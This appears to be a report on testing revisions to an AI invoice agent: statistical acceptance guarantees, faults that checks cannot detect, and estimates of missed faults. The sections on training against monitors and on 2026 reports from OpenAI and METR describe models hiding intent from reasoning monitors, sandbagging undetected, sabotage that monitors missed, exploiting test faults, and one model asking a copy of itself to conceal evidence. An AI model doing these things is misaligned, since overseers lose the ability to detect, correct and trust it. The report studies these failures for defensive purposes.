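With only 200 validation examples, one variant of the Statistical Gödel Machine accepted nothing, and the other accepted three revisions in 30 runs. Both would have accepted more with more data. The simple rule ended only about a point behind TRUST despite accepting bad revisions, because it also accepted many more good ones. TRUST did far better than its guarantee required, so the guarantee explains only part of its success. PACE had a lower error rate than TRUST without any guarantee for the sequence of tests.

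### The guarantee and its premises

The probability that the company ever accepts a revision that does not raise the expected score is at most α if three conditions hold. The company must finalize each revision before testing it. Whatever happened in earlier rounds, test k must have a probability of at most α_k of accepting a revision that does not raise the expected score. Finally, all the α_k must add up to at most α.

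How far to trust an accepted revision depends on how often the proposer has good ideas, as well as on the test's error budget. A 5% budget therefore does not mean that each accepted revision has a 95% chance of being good. If 1,000 companies with that budget test only useless revisions, up to 50 of them may accept one, and all of those acceptances will be wrong.

"Expected score" means the average score the company's evaluator gives on the kind of cases the test draws from. The guarantee is therefore useful for judging the agent only if three further premises hold.

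The score used to accept revisions must measure what matters. Sun, Zeng and Wang also tried a rule that accepted any revision with a proven gain in the ability to detect real effects. In the shopping example, this rule deployed a version with a false-positive rate of 81.7%. The gain in detection was real, because an agent that recommends launching almost every feature will rarely miss a good one. For the invoice agent, a proven gain in matching does not reveal faults that the metric doesn't measure, such as payments without approval.

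The guarantee holds only if future tasks resemble the test tasks. Suppose a revision makes a company's agent 5 points more accurate on domestic invoices and 10 points less accurate on foreign ones. If 10% of the test invoices are foreign, the score rises by 0.9 × 5 − 0.1 × 10 = 3.5 points, and the test rightly accepts the revision. If the company then expands abroad and 40% of its invoices are foreign, the same revision lowers accuracy by 1 point. Cai and colleagues can allow for such drift by subtracting it from the guaranteed gain, but the company has to know how large the drift is. The guarantee for the data-analysis agents also covers only the simulated scenarios. In the drug example, false-positive rates stayed at or below 5% in at least 666 of 690 other scenarios and never exceeded 5.8%.

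The evaluator must be sound, although random marking errors do not invalidate the test. If the evaluator marks 10% of answers wrongly, whichever version gave them, a true gain of 5 points shows up as 4, and the company needs about 50% more cases to detect it. Errors that favour one version are much worse. If the evaluator is a model that reads the agent's reports, a revision that makes the reports sound more confident can raise the score without improving any matches. More test cases would only make the company surer of the wrong conclusion. Wu and colleagues therefore require a separate justification for any change to the evaluator.

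### Good revisions rejected or delayed

Strict tests also reject good revisions. Wu and colleagues calculated the chance that a test with at most 512 observations would accept a modest but real improvement in their second simulation. The chance was 29% at the 5% level. At the level their budget allows for the tenth test, it was under 5%, and no test limited to 512 observations could have raised it above 15%.

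More data helps, at a cost. For one simple test, they show that the chance of missing a true gain of μ is at most β if the number of cases exceeds

(2/μ²) × (√ln(1/α_k) + √ln(1/β))²

The company would need about 7,900 cases for the first revision and 15,100 for the twentieth to detect a 5-point gain with 80% probability under the 1/k² schedule. The number of cases less than doubles even though the permitted error shrinks 400-fold, but staff have to establish the correct answers to all of them. Tests that count only disagreements usually need far fewer cases.

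Cai and colleagues measured the loss in an experiment with a programming agent. Their test accepted two of 288 proposals. In later measurements, between 26% and 39% of the proposals appeared to meet the target, depending on how the model had produced them. Many of those may have met it by luck, but further runs of one rejected proposal supported a real gain of at least 5.6 points. Its estimated contribution from former failures had been almost 15 points, but with only 48 test tasks the lower bound was 3.8, below the 5 that the rule required.

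The problem gets worse as the agent gets better, because the remaining improvements are smaller. Cai and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, the number of evaluations needed grows at least in inverse proportion to the remaining gap to a perfect score, so halving the gap at least doubles the number. Wu and colleagues add that, if each test can supply only a limited amount of evidence, the expected number of revisions accepted by a system with a fixed lifetime budget is finite, even if the system runs forever.

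A company can reduce these losses by screening revisions on separate development cases and formally testing only the promising ones, since only formal tests use up the budget. It can also choose the type of bound based on how much damage an error would do. A bound per revision may be enough for a wording change that staff can reverse the same day. ZayxShawn considers even that too strict where real gains are likely to be tiny and missing one would do more harm than a wrong acceptance.

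The company can test a rejected revision again, but how it does so depends on the type of test. If it fixed the number of invoices in advance, it cannot add more to the same test after a disappointing result. It has to start a new test with a smaller share of the budget. With an e-process, it can keep adding fresh invoices and continue from the evidence it already has.

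## Faults that the checks do not detect

An acceptance test can reject a revision only for faults that its evaluator recognises. Suppose none of the checks in version 2 of the invoice workflow compares the bank account on an invoice with the account the supplier has used before. If somebody sends a forged invoice with a new account number, the agent pays the wrong account and the run passes. The company can repair the workflow after every failed check and still never fix this fault.

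### How repairs change what remains

If a check finds some kinds of fault easily and others hardly ever, and the company repairs only what the check finds, each round of repairs raises the share of remaining faults that the check is unlikely to find.

Suppose a workflow has 100 faults. In each cycle, the check has a 50% chance of finding each of 80 faults, but it can never find the other 20. If faults are fixed once found, the undetectable ones make up about 20 / (20 + 80/2ⁿ) of the faults that remain after n cycles.

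| Cycles completed | Detectable faults left | Undetectable faults left | Undetectable share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 20 | 20% |
| 1 | 40 | 20 | 33% |
| 2 | 20 | 20 | 50% |
| 3 | 10 | 20 | 67% |
| 5 | 2.5 | 20 | 89% |

The workflow now has 22.5 faults, down from 100, but the check has become a poor guide to how many remain. In the sixth cycle it will find about one fault, and a manager may conclude that the agent is nearly free of faults when about 20 remain.

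The conclusion holds even if every fault can be detected. If the check has a 5% chance per cycle of finding each of the 20 hard-to-find faults, they still make up 86% of the faults that remain after five cycles. The premise about repairs is less certain, because a company that rewrites its payment step for an unrelated reason may remove an undetected fault by accident. The count also leaves out severity.

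An experiment in *The Elephant-Goldfish Model for software design review* (Farrag, 2026) supports the first premise. Farrag planted faults in 47 public software design documents, including 141 omissions of decisions that the developer had made in conversation. A model that saw only the document reviewed each one three times. It found 79 of the omissions in all three reviews, 19 in only one or two, and 43 in none. A single review found 62% on average. If the reviews had been independent, the three together would have found about 95%, but they found 70%. Other models judged which faults each review had found. Farrag tested these judge models on constructed examples but not against independent human judgments.

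### When revisions add faults

Revisions also introduce faults. Suppose each cycle in the example adds four detectable faults and one undetectable fault. The total falls to about 35 after six cycles and then rises by almost one per cycle, because the check keeps the detectable faults at about eight while the undetectable ones accumulate. After 72 cycles the workflow has 100 faults again.

Throughout this time, the number of faults the check detects keeps falling, from 40 in the first cycle towards four. A company that measured progress by this number would see steady improvement long after the workflow had begun to get worse.

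### Selection and adaptation

These examples involve no attempt to escape the check. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) describes a medical case of the same kind. Models trained to recognise pneumonia on X-rays were partly recognising which hospital had taken the picture, because some hospitals had more pneumonia patients and the training favoured whatever raised the score. The models did much worse on unfamiliar scans.

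Repeated acceptance tests can select a version that passes by luck in the same way. In a comment on Anthropic's published safety assessment of Claude 4, the commentator nostalgebraist argued that if a developer keeps adjusting a model until it passes the same tests, the released model is certain to pass, whether or not it is safe.

An agent or optimiser that adapts to the verifier can also turn detectable faults into undetectable ones. If one in ten repairs in the original example only hides the fault, the workflow has about 28 undetectable faults after five cycles instead of 20. In both cases the check finds 40, 20, 10, 5 and 2.5 faults in the five cycles, so an overseer cannot tell from these counts whether faults were repaired or hidden.

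### Training against a monitor

The clearest evidence of adaptation comes from training. In 2025, Baker and colleagues at OpenAI found that a monitor that read a model's reasoning caught more cheating on programming tasks than one that saw only its actions. Based on the same work, OpenAI warned that penalising the reasoning can teach a model to hide its intent while it continues to cheat. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) calls this co-adaptation, in which developers improve the monitor and the model adapts, making its misconduct harder to detect until they improve the monitor again.

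An accurate monitor can still fail when a model is trained against it. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026), researchers penalised a model whenever a monitor flagged its work, and the model consistently learned to cheat anyway. Simulated monitors that were less accurate, but whose errors were uncorrelated, worked better. A plausible explanation is that a model can learn to exploit a regular blind spot but not a random error. A company that tests its monitor only on ordinary runs therefore doesn't know how well the monitor will work once a model is optimising against it.

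OpenAI's policy is to hide a model's reasoning from the automated graders that score the model during training. But according to Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, graders read the reasoning in some of the training of recent OpenAI models. OpenAI's analysis found no clear damage to monitoring, and Redwood mostly agreed with the analysis.

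### What OpenAI and METR reported in 2026

Newer models' reasoning has nevertheless become less useful to monitors. OpenAI's *Safety overview* for GPT-6 Astra (3 September 2026) reports that Astra has more control over its written reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers told Astra to evade monitoring, it could underperform on purpose without detection and sometimes carried out sabotage tasks that OpenAI's internal monitors missed. OpenAI found no sign of messages hidden in innocent-looking text. It stresses that most of the evidence on evasion comes from tests in which testers told the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra breaks safety restrictions less often than Sol.

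In a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misconduct as Sol. Astra may have committed less misconduct, or it may have committed as much as Sol while the monitor missed more of it. The flag counts alone cannot distinguish between these explanations, though OpenAI's separate alignment tests support the first. OpenAI concludes that auditors need methods that do not depend on the model's reasoning.

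Astra uses looped transformers, an architecture that passes its calculations through the same layers repeatedly. Fortune (2026) reports that several outside experts were less worried about Astra than about other companies taking the technique further, until people could not read a model's reasoning at all. They did not think the technique necessarily made Astra's own reasoning harder to monitor.

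METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol in June shows how much a result can depend on detecting cheating. METR (2026) estimated Sol's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. Sol exploited faults in the tests or used forbidden strategies more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same harness. Counting these attempts as failures gave a time horizon of 11.3 hours (95% interval 5 to 40). Leaving them out gave 71 hours (95% interval 13 to 11,400), and counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. METR considers none of these figures robust. Even when METR counted detected cheating as failure, any cheating it missed would have counted as success.

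METR found it reassuring that Sol's misconduct was so easy to see, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse tendencies. METR might worry more if later models showed much less misconduct, because those models could have learned to avoid detection. In incidents that OpenAI shared with METR, Sol had already tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misconduct.

By this reasoning, both many visible faults and few can be bad news. To interpret a fall in the number, a reader needs to know how it happened. A developer who closed a loophole and never trained on the monitor's output has a better claim to real improvement than one who trained on it. METR says that nobody outside the developer can check this before a release, because doing so takes deep access to the developer's internal systems. OpenAI had to approve METR's post, though METR says that it did not change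 any of its conclusions as a result.

### Whether this applies to editing a workflow

The invoice company edits its workflow instead of training its model, and this has two advantages. The company can read every edit, and the model cannot gradually learn, through changes to its weights, to write misleading reasoning.

However, choosing among revisions is also a form of optimisation. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) compares how systems exploit a faulty evaluator through changes to weights, selection among outputs, and changes to text. Wahi concludes that these methods cannot be ranked by risk using only how far a system has moved from its starting point. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) tested how well similar methods find loopholes in regulations. The table gives the percentage of loopholes found in three sets of rules.

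| Method | Historical | Synthetic | Fictional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of several answers | 53.8% | 44.2% | 60.6% |
| Repeatedly revised prompt | 42.8% | 46.5% | 50.9% |
| Evolved prompts | 53.4% | 52.4% | 59.5% |
| Reinforcement learning | 61.3% | 52.0% | 52.1% |

Only reinforcement learning changes the weights, and it did best only on the historical rules. These figures cover finding loopholes, not hiding them from a monitor.

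Models that revise harnesses also cheat. *Evo-Bench* (2026) let a model read an agent's traces, expected answers and scores, and edit the agent's harness. The researchers had to add controls against three kinds of cheating. Only one of the models they tested, MiniMax M3, tried to evade the software that looked for cheating. On this evidence, the findings about exploiting a faulty check apply fairly well to workflow edits, but those about learned concealment apply much less.

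A model with fixed weights may still have learned to cheat or conceal during its original training. METR did not train GPT-5.6 Sol, and the model still cheated. A written instruction may not be enough to stop this. Rogero reproduces a METR test from 2025 in which a model cheated in 80% of attempts. The rate was still 80% when the instructions included "Please do not cheat", and it was 95% when they asked the model to use only methods that the task's designer likely intended. Rogero does not give the number of attempts, so the increase may be due to chance.

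The company can use its monitor's alerts to find faults, but if it keeps whichever revision produces the fewest alerts, it will favour revisions that make the agent's notes less informative as well as those that make its payments correct. It should test a repair to the approval search by looking in the approvals system.

### Planted faults

One way to measure what a check misses is to plant faults and count how many the check finds. If the company puts 50 faulty invoices through the workflow and the check finds 45, its detection rate on such faults is 90%.

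A detection rate measured with planted faults applies only to faults like the planted ones. Suppose the workflow in the original example has been through five cycles, so that 22.5 faults remain, and the check finds 1.25 of them in the sixth. If the company plants only detectable faults, it measures a detection rate of 50% and estimates that there were 2.5 faults. If it plants detectable and undetectable faults in the original proportion of four to one, it measures 40% and estimates about three. Both estimates are far too low. The second is wrong because five cycles of repairs have removed most of the detectable faults, so the remaining faults are no longer in the original proportion.

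Published tests of detectors have similar weaknesses. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) audited eleven evaluations of software that looks for attacks in agents' traces. Attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the samples, far more than most companies would see, and six of the evaluations reported no test on data from a second source. One detector ranked a random attack above a random harmless run 88% of the time, but only 7.6% of its alerts were correct when Abbasi and colleagues set the attack rate at 2%. The share of correct alerts varied from 3.9% to 11.7% when only the mix of harmless runs changed.

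Planted faults are therefore most useful for showing that a check misses a particular kind of fault. In Farrag's experiment, the model that saw only the document found 88% of the faults visible in it, but almost none of the requirements that contradicted an agreement made only in conversation. Farrag had chosen conflicts that could not be seen without the conversation, so the misses were expected, but an average over both kinds of fault would have hidden them.

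### Checks that never guide a revision

The company can also reserve some checks and never use their results to write or choose revisions. *Evo-Bench* does this with its final test, which starts only after the harness is frozen and returns nothing to the model that edited it. The reserved check for the invoice agent has to look for something different from the old checks, which would overlook a forged bank account on new invoices too. For example, an auditor could telephone ten suppliers every quarter and compare account numbers.

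When a reserved check fails, the company has to repair the fault, and the check has then guided a revision. nostalgebraist acknowledges this problem and suggests using some tests much less often, ideally only once, after all other work is done. One of the people who wrote Anthropic's assessment replied that they had kept no test aside until the end, but had relied less on tests whose results they had already used in training. Another said that they kept inventing new tests instead of repeating a fixed set, but conceded that a developer could still keep revising until the testers ran out of ideas. A company that finds a forged account through its telephone calls should add an account comparison to the workflow and then choose a different reserved check.

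### Evidence from another source

A verifier with different evidence can find faults that the old check could not. When Farrag gave a reviewing model the conversation in which the developer had made the decisions, the model found 95% of the omissions, compared with 62% without the conversation. Of 140 omissions that two document-only reviews had missed, a further review without the conversation found 11, and a review with it found 121. Detection of faults visible in the document hardly changed.

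More elaborate reviews of the same document did not help. A five-stage review by several agents found 54% of the omissions and took five times as long as a single review. A version that ran on a different company's model found only 7 of the 43 omissions that the single reviewer had missed every time. However, the conversations were artificial and stated each missing decision once, clearly. Real conversations may obscure a decision or contradict it later.

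In the original example, a sixth cycle of the old check would remove about one fault. A new check that found half of the 20 faults the old check cannot detect would remove ten. The company therefore gains far more by adding the suppliers' own records than by running its existing checks again. But checks against those records will also miss some faults, and repeating them will remove fewer faults each cycle.

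### Two reviewers and the faults both missed

If two people review the same traces separately, the overlap between their findings gives an estimate of what both missed. *Context Engineering* (2026) names this the Lincoln-Petersen estimator and credits Eick and colleagues with applying it to software inspections. If the reviewers find n₁ and n₂ faults, with m in common, the estimated total is

N = n₁n₂ / m

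Suppose two reviewers find 30 and 24 faults, with 18 in common. The second reviewer found 18 of the first reviewer's 30, or 60%. If the second reviewer found 60% of all faults, their 24 come from a total of 40. Together the two found 30 + 24 − 18 = 36 different faults, which leaves an estimated four unseen.

The estimate assumes that the second reviewer is equally likely to find a fault whether or not the first reviewer found it. Suppose the workflow has another 20 faults that neither reviewer can recognise, such as payments to forged accounts when both have only the invoice. The counts would still be 30, 24 and 18, and the estimate of unseen faults would still be four, but the true number would be 24. Faults that are hard but not impossible for both reviewers to find also make the estimate too low, though by less. If the reviewers specialise, so that one mainly reads domestic invoices and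 the other foreign ones, they find fewer of the same faults and the estimate is too high.

Farrag's counts show how large the error can be. Two reviews by the document-only model found 88 omissions each on average, with about 82 in common. The formula gives a total of about 95, of which the two reviews had found 94, so the company would believe it had missed at most one. There were actually 141, so the reviews had missed about 47. *Context Engineering* concludes that two or three structured passes find nearly all defects, but this cannot be true of reviewers that miss so many of the same omissions.

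More reviewers and better formulas help with part of the problem. *Predicting Defect Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness* (2014) gives four inspectors as the minimum for a suitable estimate. *Effective Automated Decision Support for Managing Crowdtesting* (2018) lists models that allow for differences in how skilled reviewers are and how visible faults are. None of these methods can count a fault that every reviewer will miss, because it never appears in the data. The company should therefore treat four as a probable minimum and choose reviewers who have different evidence, such as one with the traces and one with the suppliers' account records.
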